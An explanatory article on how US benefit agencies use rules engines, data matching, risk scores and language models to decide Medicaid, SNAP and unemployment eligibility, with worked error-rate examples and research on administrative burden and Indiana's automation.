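# Automated eligibility decisions in public benefits and the risk of AI-driven coverage loss

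## How public benefits are decided and where computers enter

An automated eligibility decision is one in which software does some or all of the work a caseworker once did to decide a public benefit: collecting a person's details, comparing them with other records, applying the rules and sending out the result. Governments use such software for health insurance, food aid, unemployment pay and other cash benefits. It can settle a simple case in minutes and keep people on a benefit without any action on their part. It can also cut off people who qualify, and because the same software handles every case, one bad rule may cut off thousands of them before anybody notices.

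Much of the evidence comes from the United States, particularly from three programmes. Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (formerly food stamps), helps low-income households buy food. Unemployment insurance pays a weekly sum to people who have lost a job. The states run all three under federal rules, so each state applies the same federal rule with its own forms, staff and computers.

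Medicaid sets a separate income limit for each group it covers, including children, pregnant women, parents and disabled people. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 added non-pregnant adults with incomes up to 133 percent of the federal poverty level, according to the Federal Register's *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026). A standard allowance raises the effective limit to 138 percent, or about $37,700 a year for a family of three. In states that never adopted this expansion, the median limit for parents is 40 percent of the poverty level, or about $10,900 for the same family, according to *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* (Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues, 2026), a survey of state officials for the health research organisation KFF.

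### One Medicaid case from start to finish

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, uses hypothetical people to explain its renewal rules to the states. One of them, in its *Implementation of “Eligibility Redeterminations,” Section 71107* (2026), is David, who applies on June 5, 2027 as a member of the expansion group. Suppose also that he is single, earns $1,500 a month in a warehouse, and lives in a state where his monthly income limit is $1,800.

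David can apply for Medicaid online, as people now can in every state. After he applies, the agency has 45 days to decide, or 90 if he applies on the basis of disability, according to *Timely determination of eligibility* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The agency may not use the time limit as a waiting period or deny him because the time ran out.

The agency then verifies what David reported. For many facts it may accept his signed statement, which is called self-attestation; citizenship and immigration status are the main exceptions. For income it checks other records, such as state wage files, tax data, Social Security data and SNAP records. Under the verification rules in the eCFR, David's figure and the records need only be "reasonably compatible", which for income means that both fall on the same side of the limit. If the wage file shows $1,650 a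 month, the agency accepts David's $1,500 and may not ask him for pay stubs. If the file shows $1,950, perhaps because he worked overtime that quarter, the agency must ask him for an explanation or documents and give him reasonable time to reply. It may not deny him benefits based on the file alone.

The eligibility determination is the official decision on whether David qualifies. He must meet every condition of his group, including, from January 2027, a requirement to show work or similar activity. If he fails the test for the expansion group, the agency must consider every other group he might belong to before finding him ineligible. In CMS's example, David passes, and his coverage runs from June 1 through November 30, 2027.

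He learns the result from a written notice. If he is approved, the notice must state the basis and start date of his coverage and the changes he must report. If he is refused, it must give specific reasons and explain how to appeal. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), a study of SNAP decisions in California, points out that when the internal process is automated or opaque, the notice is often the only public account of how the agency applied the rules.

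Renewal is the periodic check on whether David still qualifies. For most people on Medicaid, it happens once a year. For adults in the expansion group, it will happen every six months, starting with renewals scheduled on or after January 1, 2027. The agency must first check the records it can already access, a step called ex parte verification. If those records show that David still qualifies, the agency renews his coverage and notifies him, and he doesn't have to sign or return anything. If the records are insufficient or suggest he no longer qualifies, CMS requires the state to send him a renewal form, filled in with the information it already has, and give him at least 30 days to return it.

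CMS assumes in one example that a state needs about 60 days to complete a renewal, and in another about 90. At 60 days, David's renewal would open around October 1, four months after his coverage began. An adult on a six-month cycle will therefore spend at least a third of the year under review, even if his circumstances haven't changed.

The agency may terminate David's coverage because it finds that his income has risen above the limit, or because his renewal form never came back. The second is a procedural denial, and he may still qualify. In either case, he must get at least 10 days' notice. Brooks and colleagues report that in 44 states the eligibility system automatically closes the case on or shortly after the renewal date if no renewal information has arrived. This can close the case of someone whose form did arrive but is sitting unprocessed in a mailroom or an online account. By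 January 2026, 38 states had a way to flag returned paperwork from any source and hold the case open, up from 33 a year earlier.

States can also review a person's eligibility between renewals. Fourteen states run periodic income checks, most of them quarterly, and every state must reassess a case when it receives information that might affect eligibility. Only nine states give people at least 30 days to respond when outside data suggest that they no longer qualify.

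If David loses coverage because he missed the form, he can send it within 90 days and the agency must reconsider his case without a new application, under the federal renewal rule reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Periodic renewal of Medicaid eligibility*. If he thinks the decision is wrong, he can ask for a fair hearing before an impartial official. Under *Fair Hearings for Applicants and Beneficiaries* in the eCFR, he generally keeps his coverage in the meantime if he asks before the termination takes effect.

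### How SNAP and unemployment insurance differ

SNAP is one of sixteen federal nutrition programmes that together affect one in four Americans each year, according to the US Department of Agriculture, or USDA (2024). A Medicaid agency mostly decides whether someone qualifies, but a SNAP agency must also decide how much a household should get each month. That amount depends on income, expenses and who lives in the household, so an agency can be right about eligibility and still set the benefit $80 too high or too low.

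Federal law allows only public employees hired under a state merit system to conduct SNAP interviews and decide eligibility, as USDA reminds the states, whereas a Medicaid agency can renew a person's coverage from records without speaking to anyone. States still have a new reason to look to software for help with SNAP. The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but from October 2027 states with high payment error rates will have to pay part of it.

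Half the states use the same computer system to determine eligibility for SNAP, cash assistance, and Medicaid for most children and working-age adults. Sharing a system makes it easy to reuse verified income data, but a fault in it can disrupt a family's food assistance and health insurance in the same month.

Eligibility for unemployment insurance depends on a claimant's past wages and why the job ended, not on poverty. The claimant must also be able to work, available for work and, as a rule, looking for it, and typically confirms this every week or two. The former employer, whose payroll taxes fund the system, may dispute the claim. Many decisions therefore depend on a disputed fact that a wage file cannot settle, such as whether the claimant quit or was laid off. Because the money has often gone out by the time a doubt arises, a mistake frequently leads to a demand that the claimant repay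 it.

### Four kinds of automation

Software enters these cases in four main forms. They differ most in how close each comes to making the decision.

A rules engine applies eligibility rules that people have written as explicit instructions, such as "if a single adult's monthly income exceeds $1,800, refuse." Its answer becomes the decision unless a worker steps in. The same facts always give the same result, so a mistake in a rule is repeated in every case it affects. Simple bots also follow explicit rules. In Illinois, a bot processes SNAP periodic reports on which the household has marked no changes and passes all others to a worker, according to USDA's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025).

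Data matching compares a person's case with other records, such as the wage file in David's case. A match is evidence that can support or contradict what the person has said, and under the Medicaid rules the agency cannot end coverage because of a match until it has asked the person about it. When a match is fed into a rules engine, though, it can determine the outcome of a case. Ex parte renewals use matches in this way to renew a person's coverage. In Texas, a SNAP bot looks for perfect matches between the state's cases and death records, then updates the matched cases so that a notice of adverse action goes out to any one-person household.

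Another tool is the risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely a case is to involve error or fraud. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated a typical design. A model learns from past cases that auditors have checked, using facts such as household size, income, shelter costs and the time since the last approval. It then estimates the probability that the benefit in each new case is wrong by more than a set tolerance ($56 in 2024), and staff review the cases from the highest probability down. The score does not identify the error, and a case at the top of the list may have none. A risk score used this way only selects cases for review, and many states already use this approach for SNAP.

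The newest tools are language models and other software that reads documents. Brooks and colleagues found that five states use AI to extract items such as income or Social Security numbers from uploaded documents, and that seven use it to help caseworkers look up policy. Most of these tools prepare information or make recommendations. Chohlas-Wood envisions a review system in which a language model would read the whole case file and flag problems, such as wages typed in by a worker that do not match the pay stub, for an experienced reviewer to confirm or dismiss. It could not flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file would show it.

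A language model could also decide eligibility. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared a rules engine with eight language models that received the same British citizenship rules and applicant data and had to decide whether the person was eligible. On the English-language requirement, every frontier model tested scored 100 percent, while GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, scored 48.8 percent. The choice of model can therefore matter as much as the decision to use one, and an agency processing millions of cases has a financial reason to prefer a cheap model.

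In practice the four kinds are used together, so the labels "recommends" and "selects" can mislead. Imagine that a document reader extracts $1,950 from a blurred pay stub that in fact shows $1,450. A matching program compares the figure with what David reported and finds a conflict. The system sends a letter to his old address, and a rules engine closes the case when the deadline passes. David loses his coverage because of an error by the document reader, which had no authority to decide his case.

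States need only notify USDA when they introduce bots that follow fixed rules, but must get its approval in advance for AI and for other advanced tools outside its list of examples. This distinction is reasonable for deciding which tools need scrutiny before launch, though it is a poor guide to where the harm has come from. Most of the well-known failures in this field, including Australia's debt scheme and Michigan's unemployment fraud system, involved simple software such as fixed rules, crude record matches, online forms and automatic deadlines. The Dutch childcare benefit affair, in which a self-learning risk model played a part, is more of an exception. States are now adding language models to these older systems rather than replacing them. "AI-driven" coverage loss is therefore best understood to include both the newer models and the rules, matches and deadlines that turn their output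 into a decision.

### Why a wrong decision does damage quickly

Medicaid agencies usually must send a termination notice at least ten days before coverage ends. A letter that takes four days to arrive, or sits unopened over a long weekend, uses up much of that time. Correcting a mistaken termination is slower, since even a new application can take the agency 45 days to decide.

Few of the people affected can likely cover such a gap with their own money, because the income limits are so low. A parent of two at the median Medicaid limit in a non-expansion state has about $910 a month for the whole family. Income is not the same as savings, but federal rules also cap what Medicaid may charge because enrollees have little ability to pay. A gap in SNAP is even harder to cover, because the benefit pays for much or all of a household's groceries.

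Medicaid has traditionally reduced the harm from gaps in coverage by paying some past bills. Coverage could reach back up to three months before the month of application if the person had qualified throughout. For adults in the expansion group, CMS notes, that limit shrinks to one month for applications made from January 2027. Someone in that group who lost coverage in February, was hospitalized in March and reapplied in May would have had the March bill covered under the old limit, but under the new one coverage would reach back only to April.

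## What counts as a wrongful denial and how it is measured

A wrongful denial occurs when someone who meets the substantive rules for a benefit, such as the income limit, is refused it or loses it. A wrongful approval occurs when an agency grants or renews a benefit for someone who does not meet those rules. In SNAP, either error can be partial because the state also sets the benefit amount.

A procedural denial may or may not be wrongful. If David is denied because his renewal form never came back, the denial is wrongful if he still earns $1,500 a month, but not if he has taken a job at $2,600 a month with health insurance and thrown the form away. In both cases, the agency's file shows only that it sent a form and got no reply by the deadline. Only evidence from outside the file, such as a later wage record or a phone call to David, could show whether the denial was wrongful, and the agency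 has little reason to look for it after closing the case.

A wrongful denial in this sense can be lawful. An agency that sent the right form to the right address and waited the full 30 days may have followed every rule in ending an eligible person's coverage. An agency can also break the rules when it refuses an ineligible household, for instance by giving the wrong reason in the notice. Official statistics mostly count broken rules, so they give only a rough idea of how many eligible people are denied or lose benefits.

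### A worked example

Accuracy figures for eligibility systems are easy to misread. Suppose a state has 100,000 Medicaid renewals due, and 95,000 of these people are still eligible. The state's records confirm that 74,000 of them are eligible, so it renews their coverage without asking for anything. It asks the other 21,000 eligible people and the 5,000 ineligible people for documents. A quarter of the 21,000 do not respond, so 5,250 eligible people lose coverage. All 5,000 ineligible people also lose it, because they either don't respond or send documents showing that they earn too much.

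The state decided 94,750 of 100,000 cases correctly, an accuracy of 94.75 percent. But of the 10,250 people whose coverage it ended, 5,250, or 51 percent, were eligible. Renewing everyone without checking anything would have been 95 percent accurate. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because most people up for renewal qualify, and the 74,000 easy cases make up most of the total.

The share of terminations that are wrong depends heavily on how many eligible people fail to answer:

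| Eligible people who do not answer | Eligible people cut off | All terminations | Share of terminations that are wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,500 | 15,500 | 68% | 89.50% |
| 25% | 5,250 | 10,250 | 51% | 94.75% |
| 10% | 2,100 | 7,100 | 30% | 97.90% |
| 5% | 1,050 | 6,050 | 17% | 98.95% |

Eligible people who don't respond outnumber the 5,000 ineligible people once the nonresponse rate passes about 24 percent. Better records also help. If they confirmed 85,000 eligible people instead of 74,000, the state would need papers from only 10,000 other eligible people. With a quarter of those still not responding, 2,500 would lose coverage, a third of all terminations.

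The example favors the state in one respect by assuming that the checks catch every ineligible person. If the records wrongly confirmed 1,000 ineligible people as eligible, 57 percent of the terminations would be wrong. A real state could not calculate any of these shares from its own files, because it would see only 10,250 terminations, most of them probably with the same code for missing information.

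### What the official measures count

CMS checks Medicaid payments through its Payment Error Rate Measurement programme. Reviewers examine samples of payments from about 17 states a year, so each state is reviewed every three years. They look for improper payments, meaning those that a state should not have made, made in the wrong amount, or cannot support with the required documents. For 2025 the estimated rate was 6.12 percent, or $37.39 billion out of $611 billion in federal Medicaid spending, according to CMS's *2025 Medicaid & CHIP Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2026). The eligibility component was 4.42 percent, up from 3.31 percent in 2024.

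The reviewers sample payments, so they can find money spent on someone who did not qualify, but they will miss a person whom the state cut off by mistake and no longer pays for. In the invented state, all 89,750 people still enrolled are eligible, so with perfect paperwork its eligibility error rate would be zero despite the 5,250 wrongful denials.

The eligibility rate also varies too much to reliably measure the share of people who are ineligible. For the 17 states CMS reviewed most recently, it was 20.60 percent in 2019, 5.36 percent in 2022 and 1.17 percent in 2025. The share of ineligible people in those states is unlikely to have fallen that far in six years. CMS introduced a new review method in 2019, and pandemic rules that temporarily kept most people enrolled affected the later results. The national rate of 4.42 percent is higher than the rate for any of the three groups of states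 reviewed from 2023 to 2025 (3.90, 1.53 and 1.17 percent), so it cannot be a simple average of them. Its rise since 2024 is therefore weak evidence that states got worse.

One of SNAP's two measures, the payment error rate, is the share of benefit dollars that states paid in the wrong amount. USDA (2026) put it at 10.62 percent for fiscal year 2025, or $10.1 billion. *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum 2026) attributes 9.28 percentage points of this to overpayments and 1.33 to underpayments. It was published by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that opposes the recent SNAP cuts. The underpayments, roughly $1.3 billion in the year, are money that eligible households should have received. The rate leaves out households that a state wrongly turns away altogether. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger advocacy group, points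 out that a state could bring its payment error rate to zero by denying every application.

USDA judges denials by the case and procedural error rate. Reviewers examine the decision, procedure, notice and timing in cases where a state denied, terminated or suspended benefits, and a fault in any of these makes the case an error. The national rate for fiscal year 2024 was 43.81 percent, and state rates ranged from 7.07 percent in South Dakota to 82.30 percent in Georgia, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025).

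The error rate counts faulty notices and late action as well as wrong decisions, so a rate of 44 percent does not mean that 44 percent of the households were eligible. *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, breaks down the 2023 rate of 44.5 percent. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17 percent of cases. Notices were inaccurate in 18 percent and unclear in 15 percent, and action was late in 13 percent. Some cases had several of these faults. FRAC misreads the measure when it writes that a rate above 50 means a state wrongly denied or cut off more than half of its eligible applicants and participants. The rate includes cases where only the notice was faulty, and it is a share of the households that lost or were refused benefits, not of all eligible households.

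The 17 percent is the closest thing to an official wrongful denial rate in these programmes, and it is probably too low. FRAC explains that if an applicant misses the eligibility interview because she cannot reach a caseworker, the state records the denial as proper, even though she may have met every substantive eligibility rule.

A state can do well on one SNAP measure and badly on the other. Utah had a payment error rate of 5.54 percent in 2025, one of the lowest in the country, but a case and procedural error rate of 67.15 percent in 2024. Massachusetts had rates of 12.49 percent and 21.08 percent for the same years. Only the payment error rate determines what share of benefits a state must pay from October 2027. A state pays nothing if its rate is below 6 percent, and otherwise 5, 10 or 15 percent, rising with the rate. Based on the 2025 rates, Utah will owe nothing in the first year,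 while Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that Massachusetts will owe about $350 million. USDA once paid bonuses to states with low case and procedural error rates, but the 2018 Farm Bill ended them. States above the national average still have to file an improvement plan, which is a much milder consequence than paying a share of benefits.

### The 3 percent penalty in Medicaid

Federal law already requires the health secretary to withhold money from a state whose eligibility-related error rate exceeds 3 percent. The secretary may waive the penalty if the state made a good faith effort to comply, as Brillman (2025) explains to the states on behalf of CMS in *“Working Families Tax Cut” Legislation, Public Law 119-21*. Because of the waivers, the penalty has had little effect. *What Made It Into Law* (2025), a summary by the Paragon Health Institute, a conservative research group that favours tighter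 checks, calls it "completely ineffective" to date.

Starting October 1, 2029, the budget law of July 2025 limits how much the secretary can waive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Health Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025), the limit is the amount by which a state's erroneous payments exceed 3 percent, minus the sum of its payments for ineligible people, overpayments to eligible people, payments for services that the programme does not cover, and payments where there is too little information to confirm eligibility.

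If a state receives $10 billion and makes $600 million in erroneous payments, the excess over 3 percent is $300 million. If $250 million of the errors fall into the listed categories, the secretary can waive up to $50 million and the state loses at least $250 million. If $400 million do, the secretary can waive nothing and the state loses the full $300 million. Park (2025) also interprets the change to mean that states will have to pay the penalties for ineligible people and services, in *Summary of P.L. 119-21, An Act to Provide for Reconciliation*, a briefing for the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid. If every state had the 2025 national eligibility error rate of 4.42 percent, the excess would total about $8.7 billion a year.

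In Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout*, Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy object that the penalty covers only errors that keep ineligible people enrolled. They expect this to push states towards strict enforcement, including when they set a predictive model's cutoff. The pressure is somewhat stronger than they describe, because enrolling an eligible person with too little documentation also counts against the state.

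Suppose the invented state had removed all 5,000 ineligible people but kept the 5,250 eligible people who did not reply. All 95,000 people left on the rolls would qualify, but reviewers might find too little information to confirm eligibility for those 5,250. If everyone costs the same to cover, that is an error rate of 5.5 percent, well over the threshold. Cutting those people off brings the rate down to zero and saves the state its share of their medical costs, while they and the hospitals that treat them bear the loss.

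It is not yet clear how states will respond to the incentive, since the Medicaid limits on waivers have not taken effect. SNAP offers an early indication. FRAC reports that states under pressure over payment errors are shortening the period between renewals, requiring more verification and dropping self-attestation. Bergh and Rosenbaum report that SNAP participation has fallen by more than 4.5 million people since the 2025 law. But the law also cut SNAP directly, so the drop doesn't show how many eligible people lost benefits because of the error rules. A state can also lower its error rate without harming anyone if it improves its records so that it needs to ask fewer people for information.

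### The case for strict checks and the reply to it

The argument for strictness is that the money is public. Legislatures set the income limits, and an agency that does not enforce them spends money on people whom the law left out, at the expense of taxpayers and possibly of those who do qualify. The sums for a single year are $37.39 billion in Medicaid and $10.1 billion in SNAP. Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins called the latest SNAP rates proof that "state accountability is severely lacking". In Medicaid, about $375 billion of the federal total goes to managed care plans, which typically receive a fixed monthly sum for each enrollee, so someone who has moved to an employer's insurance and forgotten about Medicaid can cost the public money every month without seeing a doctor.

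Many of the errors are only missing paperwork, but that doesn't show the payments were proper, because nobody can tell without the paperwork. A state that fails to check eligibility will also have few confirmed cases of ineligibility.

Improper payments include much more than payments to people who should not have received them. CMS cautions in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) that the measure "is not a measure of fraud". The agency attributed 77.17 percent of Medicaid improper payments to insufficient documentation, according to Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *CMS Quietly Releases Medicaid State Improper Payment Rates for 2025* (2026). In CMS's more detailed figures, the largest category, at $16.74 billion, is payments where reviewers had too little information to determine eligibility. Payments for people known to be ineligible for the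 programme or for the service they received came to $6.24 billion, about 1 percent of federal Medicaid spending.

By those figures, the total would range roughly from 1 percent of spending, if no undocumented eligibility case involved an ineligible person, to 4 percent, or about $24.7 billion, if every one did, including those in which the state skipped a renewal. The evidence does not show where in that range the true total falls, so neither $37 billion in waste nor a mere filing problem is a fair description.

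Bergh and Rosenbaum note that most SNAP overpayments go to households that qualify but receive the wrong amount, and that state agency mistakes caused more than half of the overpaid dollars in fiscal year 2023. Households usually have to repay the money even when the agency made the mistake.

Many of the Medicaid documentation errors also begin inside the agency. The causes CMS lists include states not verifying a required fact when they made the decision, not carrying out a renewal, or not keeping the record that would have supported the decision. A state can fix these errors by doing its own checks and saving the results. Asking more people for more documents can also complete the files, but it adds to the 21,000 eligible people in the example who must answer a letter to stay insured.

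## Administrative burden and its effect on take-up

In the invented state, a quarter of the eligible people who were asked for documents never sent them. Real people lose benefits this way too, and researchers trace much of the loss to administrative burden, the difficulties people face in dealing with an agency. Burden lowers take-up, the share of eligible people who receive a benefit. The policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan report in *Administrative burdens in the time of Covid-19* (2020) that about one in five eligible people goes without SNAP, and that even before the pandemic about one in four went without unemployment insurance. Most of this research uses their framework, which divides burden into learning, compliance and psychological costs.

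### Three kinds of cost

Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a benefit exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. About a quarter of the people entitled to the Earned Income Tax Credit, a tax refund for low-paid workers, especially those with children, don't receive it, partly because many don't know about it.

Compliance costs are the time and money people spend meeting an agency's requirements, including forms, documents, trips to an office and sometimes a professional's fee. Herd and Moynihan describe an Arizona restaurant worker who lost her job in March 2020 and sought public assistance for herself and her young daughter. She spent hours filling out forms and uploaded dozens of documents before the online system crashed. The tax credit also has a compliance cost, because people must file a tax return to get it even if they owe no tax. More than half of claimants use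 a tax preparer, and in 2013 preparers took an estimated $2.75 billion, about 5 percent of the money paid out.

Psychological costs include stigma, stress and loss of control over one's affairs. In one survey of people who probably qualified for food stamps but did not receive them, 27 percent said they would not apply. Nearly half of that group gave reasons connected with stigma, such as not wanting others to know they were poor.

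One letter can impose all three kinds of burden. If the wage file shows $1,950 for David instead of $1,500, he must work out that his overtime caused the difference, get proof from his employer, and cope with suspecting that the state thinks he lied. In *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (2025), Herd and Moynihan define burden as a person's experience of a policy as onerous, so the same letter can be a nuisance to one person and an insurmountable obstacle to another.

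Some administrative burdens are necessary, because a programme for poor people has to check that its recipients are poor. But others serve no such purpose, and officials may even want applicants to give up. Florida's governor said that his predecessor's approach to the unemployment system had been "Let's put as many kind of pointless roadblocks along the way". By May 12, 2020, the state had paid just over a quarter of the 1.9 million people who had applied since mid-March.

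### The argument that hassle can be useful

Many economists think administrative burden may have a use. An agency can observe what people earn but not what they could earn, so someone with good prospects can work fewer hours and qualify. In 1982 the economists Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that a tedious application could discourage such people. Suppose a benefit is worth $300 and applying takes ten hours. Someone who can earn $12 an hour gives up $120 worth of time and applies, while someone who can earn $40 an hour would give up $400 worth and stays away. The ten hours are wasted, but the waste may cost society less than paying benefits to people who need them least.

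The argument assumes that applying takes everyone the same number of hours. In an appendix to *Who Is Screened Out?*, the economists Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li show that the result can reverse if the application demands mental effort that people with lower earning power find harder. If the $12-an-hour worker needs 30 hours to understand the forms and the $40-an-hour worker finishes them in three, applying costs him $360 and her $120, so he gives up and she applies.

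People may also misjudge what they stand to gain. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, include both possibilities in one model. Leaving aside its effects on working hours, a person applies when

(1 + ε)B > κh + c

Here B is the benefit, ε is the person's error in estimating it, h is the hassle the agency imposes on everyone, κ measures how heavily that hassle falls on people of this type, and c is the person's own remaining cost of applying. Nichols and Zeckhauser's result requires κ to be larger for people with better prospects. If ε is zero, the people who drop out because of a little extra hassle lose almost nothing, because they were already nearly indifferent about applying. But if the worker who earns $12 an hour underestimates the $300 benefit by 70 percent, he thinks it is worth $90, decides that ten hours is too much, and loses a net $180. Judging a hassle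 therefore requires knowing why people drop out as well as who they are.

### Who drops out

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo tested the argument on about 30,000 Pennsylvanians aged 60 or over who were on Medicaid, and so probably qualified for SNAP, but did not receive it. In the first half of 2016, the researchers randomly divided these people into three equal groups. The first group received nothing. The second received a letter from the head of the state's human services department saying that they probably qualified and giving a number to call, and most of this group also received a reminder postcard. The third received nearly the same mailing, but the number was for Benefits Data Trust, a nonprofit whose staff filled out the application over the phone, helped collect documents and answered the department's questions.

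After nine months, 6 percent of the first group had enrolled in SNAP, compared with 11 percent of those who got only the letter and 18 percent of those who got both the letter and help. The letter alone cost about $20 for each additional enrollee, and the letter with help cost about $60. Adding help therefore cost roughly $90 for each further enrollee, which is small compared with an average benefit for older people of about $1,500 a year.

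The people who enrolled because of the letter or the help had higher incomes, and so received smaller benefits, than those who enrolled without either. They also had fewer hospital visits and chronic illnesses. Hassle had been keeping out the less needy, as Nichols and Zeckhauser predicted. But about 70 percent of the people in both treatment groups never called the number, and on the same measures they were needier than those who did. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo also found signs that people underestimate what they would gain from applying, and that the neediest underestimate it most. The trial therefore supports the prediction that a modest reduction in hassle draws in less needy people, but not the assumption that those who stay away have judged the benefit correctly.

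Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied the effects of closing Social Security Administration field offices. These offices help people apply for the two federal disability programmes, but state examiners make the medical decisions, so closing an office makes applying harder without changing who decides the case. The researchers compared areas whose nearest office closed with areas that lost theirs several years later, using 118 closings.

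In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10 percent and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16 percent, and the effect lasted at least two years. This amounted to 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards per zip code per quarter. If all the lost awards would have gone to people who were deterred from applying, nearly 80 percent of the people deterred would have qualified, compared with about half of ordinary applicants. The true share may be lower, because some people may have applied without proper help and been refused. The largest losses were among people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings.

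Deshpande and Li attribute 54 percent of the drop to crowding at neighboring offices and only 4 percent to longer drives. They estimate that the closings cost society $5.40 for every dollar of benefit, but the estimate depends on whom one considers deserving of support. If only people with the most severe disabilities are, the closings were worthwhile, because they mostly deterred others.

The people who risk losing benefits at renewal, which SNAP officials call recertification, have already proved that they qualify. Homonoff and Somerville (2020), in *Program Recertification Costs*, studied 39,702 SNAP renewals in San Francisco between November 2014 and November 2016. Households had to complete an interview and submit paperwork by the last day of the month. The county assigned first interview dates in order of case ID number, so whether a household got the 3rd or the 24th was effectively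 random. If only ineligible households failed renewal, the interview date would not affect the failure rate.

Households with the latest dates were 11 percentage points less likely to renew SNAP than those with the earliest, a 22 percent drop relative to the average. Households that lost SNAP only because of a late date missed an average of $579 in benefits over the next year, although the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from about $100 to $1,060. Three-quarters of these households returned to SNAP within the year, many within weeks, and the rest stayed off for at least a year.

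People assigned late interview dates were no more likely to miss the first interview, but they had less time to reschedule if they did. Text reminders may have reduced the effect of a late date, but people chose to receive them, so the evidence is only suggestive.

About a quarter of the cases in the study lost SNAP and then qualified for it again within 90 days. Even among households that stayed off for a year, 85 percent had wages below the programme's gross income limit when they lost it. Wage records leave out income such as Social Security and self-employment earnings, so some of these households will have been ineligible, but probably not most. Homonoff and Somerville (2021) conclude that households that drop out because of a late interview are as needy as the average participant. Unlike the Pennsylvania application process, the interview deadline did not select for need.

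### Indiana's attempt to replace caseworkers

Indiana provides the best evidence of how automation can affect these burdens, because the state automated the process in some counties and not others. In 2006 Governor Mitch Daniels announced a plan to modernize a welfare system that he said was plagued by errors, fraud and poor service. That December the state awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help process applications and renewals for SNAP, Medicaid and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), the federally funded cash benefit for poor families with children. This history comes mainly from Wu and Meyer's *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023), which draws on state data, court records and Virginia Eubanks's 2018 account.

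Local caseworkers in Indiana had each known a set of families and guided them through the process in person. Under the new system, people applied online or by phone, and about 1,500 of the state agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centers. Caseworkers now took tasks from a computerized queue, and a person who called twice spoke to two different operators. Because the system was meant to be paperless, clients had to resubmit documents that the state already held on paper so they could be scanned. The state kept the final say on eligibility. The contract mostly automated the flow of work, and no algorithm replaced the caseworker's judgment.

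The rollout began with 12 largely rural counties in October 2007 and reached 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. Tens of thousands of calls went unanswered. People made more mistakes on their forms without a caseworker to catch them, and the new system was stricter about mistakes. Staff often blamed the client for an error and treated it as a refusal to cooperate in establishing eligibility, which was grounds for denial. The notices didn't specify the error, so people could not tell what to fix. A single missing document was enough for a denial, even though the centers were failing to process documents that people had sent. The backlog grew from about 11,000 documents in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. Some call center workers recommended denying applications too early to make their processing times look better.

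Indiana's 2010 complaint against IBM includes the case of a woman who missed her renewal interview because she was in the hospital with terminal cancer. She called to explain but still lost her benefits. The state had an interest in blaming its contractor, but the enrollment figures do not depend on its complaint.

Indiana halted the expansion in January 2009, when 59 of its 92 counties and 48 percent of its caseload were on the new system, and ended the contract that December. It then adopted a hybrid model that returned eligibility decisions to local offices and allowed more face-to-face help.

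Wu and Meyer compared enrollment in the 59 counties with enrollment in the others, leaving out the two most populous. SNAP enrollment in the two groups had moved almost in parallel for 18 years before the rollout. After it, they diverged:

| Programme | Usual time between renewals | Change after one year | Change among people already on all three programmes | Change six years after rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
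| TANF | 6 months | −24% | −11.5% | none |
| SNAP | 6 to 12 months | −15% | −4.2% | −3%, not statistically significant |
| Medicaid | 12 months | −4% | about zero | −2% |

These are differences from what would probably have happened without the automated system. The Great Recession was raising SNAP enrollment across the state, so in many counties the system slowed enrollment growth as much as it reduced enrollment.

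The fourth column, an average over three years, helps explain why the programmes fared so differently. People enrolled in all three had the same education and health and used the same call centers whichever benefit was up for renewal, but they lost TANF much more often than SNAP and hardly ever lost Medicaid. Wu and Meyer conclude that the difference lay mainly in the burden of renewing, which was highest for TANF, with its frequent reports and short renewal intervals. Medicaid's small loss offers limited reassurance about the future, because renewals were then a year apart and adults in the expansion group will soon have to renew every six months.

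The figures measure enrollment, not wrongful denials, and some of the people who left the rolls may not have qualified. SNAP overpayments fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the country as a whole, which suggests that the system kept out some ineligible people, as the state had hoped. But that comparison is statewide and includes counties that IBM never reached. The Medicaid estimate is the least certain, and it loses statistical significance when Wu and Meyer account for neighboring counties switching together.

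State records linked to tax data show that new SNAP recipients in the automated counties had earlier incomes 8.9 percent lower than otherwise expected, so the people who failed to get in were relatively well off. But the people who left SNAP were also poorer than usual, with incomes 7.9 percent lower, and were more often disabled. This helps reconcile the findings from Pennsylvania and San Francisco. Administrative burden can deter both the least and the most needy, but people with only a slight need are more common among new applicants, and those with a lasting need are more common among people renewing. The same burden can therefore screen out less needy applicants and, a year later, remove recipients who still need help.

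### When automation removes work and when it moves it

Indiana's system replaced the caseworkers who had helped claimants, but it did only part of their job. Claimants had to find their documents again, guess what was wrong with the form and explain the case from the beginning on every call. Online and telephone services can instead make existing steps easier to complete. Homonoff and Somerville cite a 2019 study by Gray, who found that long-term exits from SNAP fell after the introduction of an online system where people could see their renewal materials and check their eligibility. They also cite work by Ganong and Liebman showing higher SNAP enrollment in states that allow renewal interviews by phone instead of only in person.

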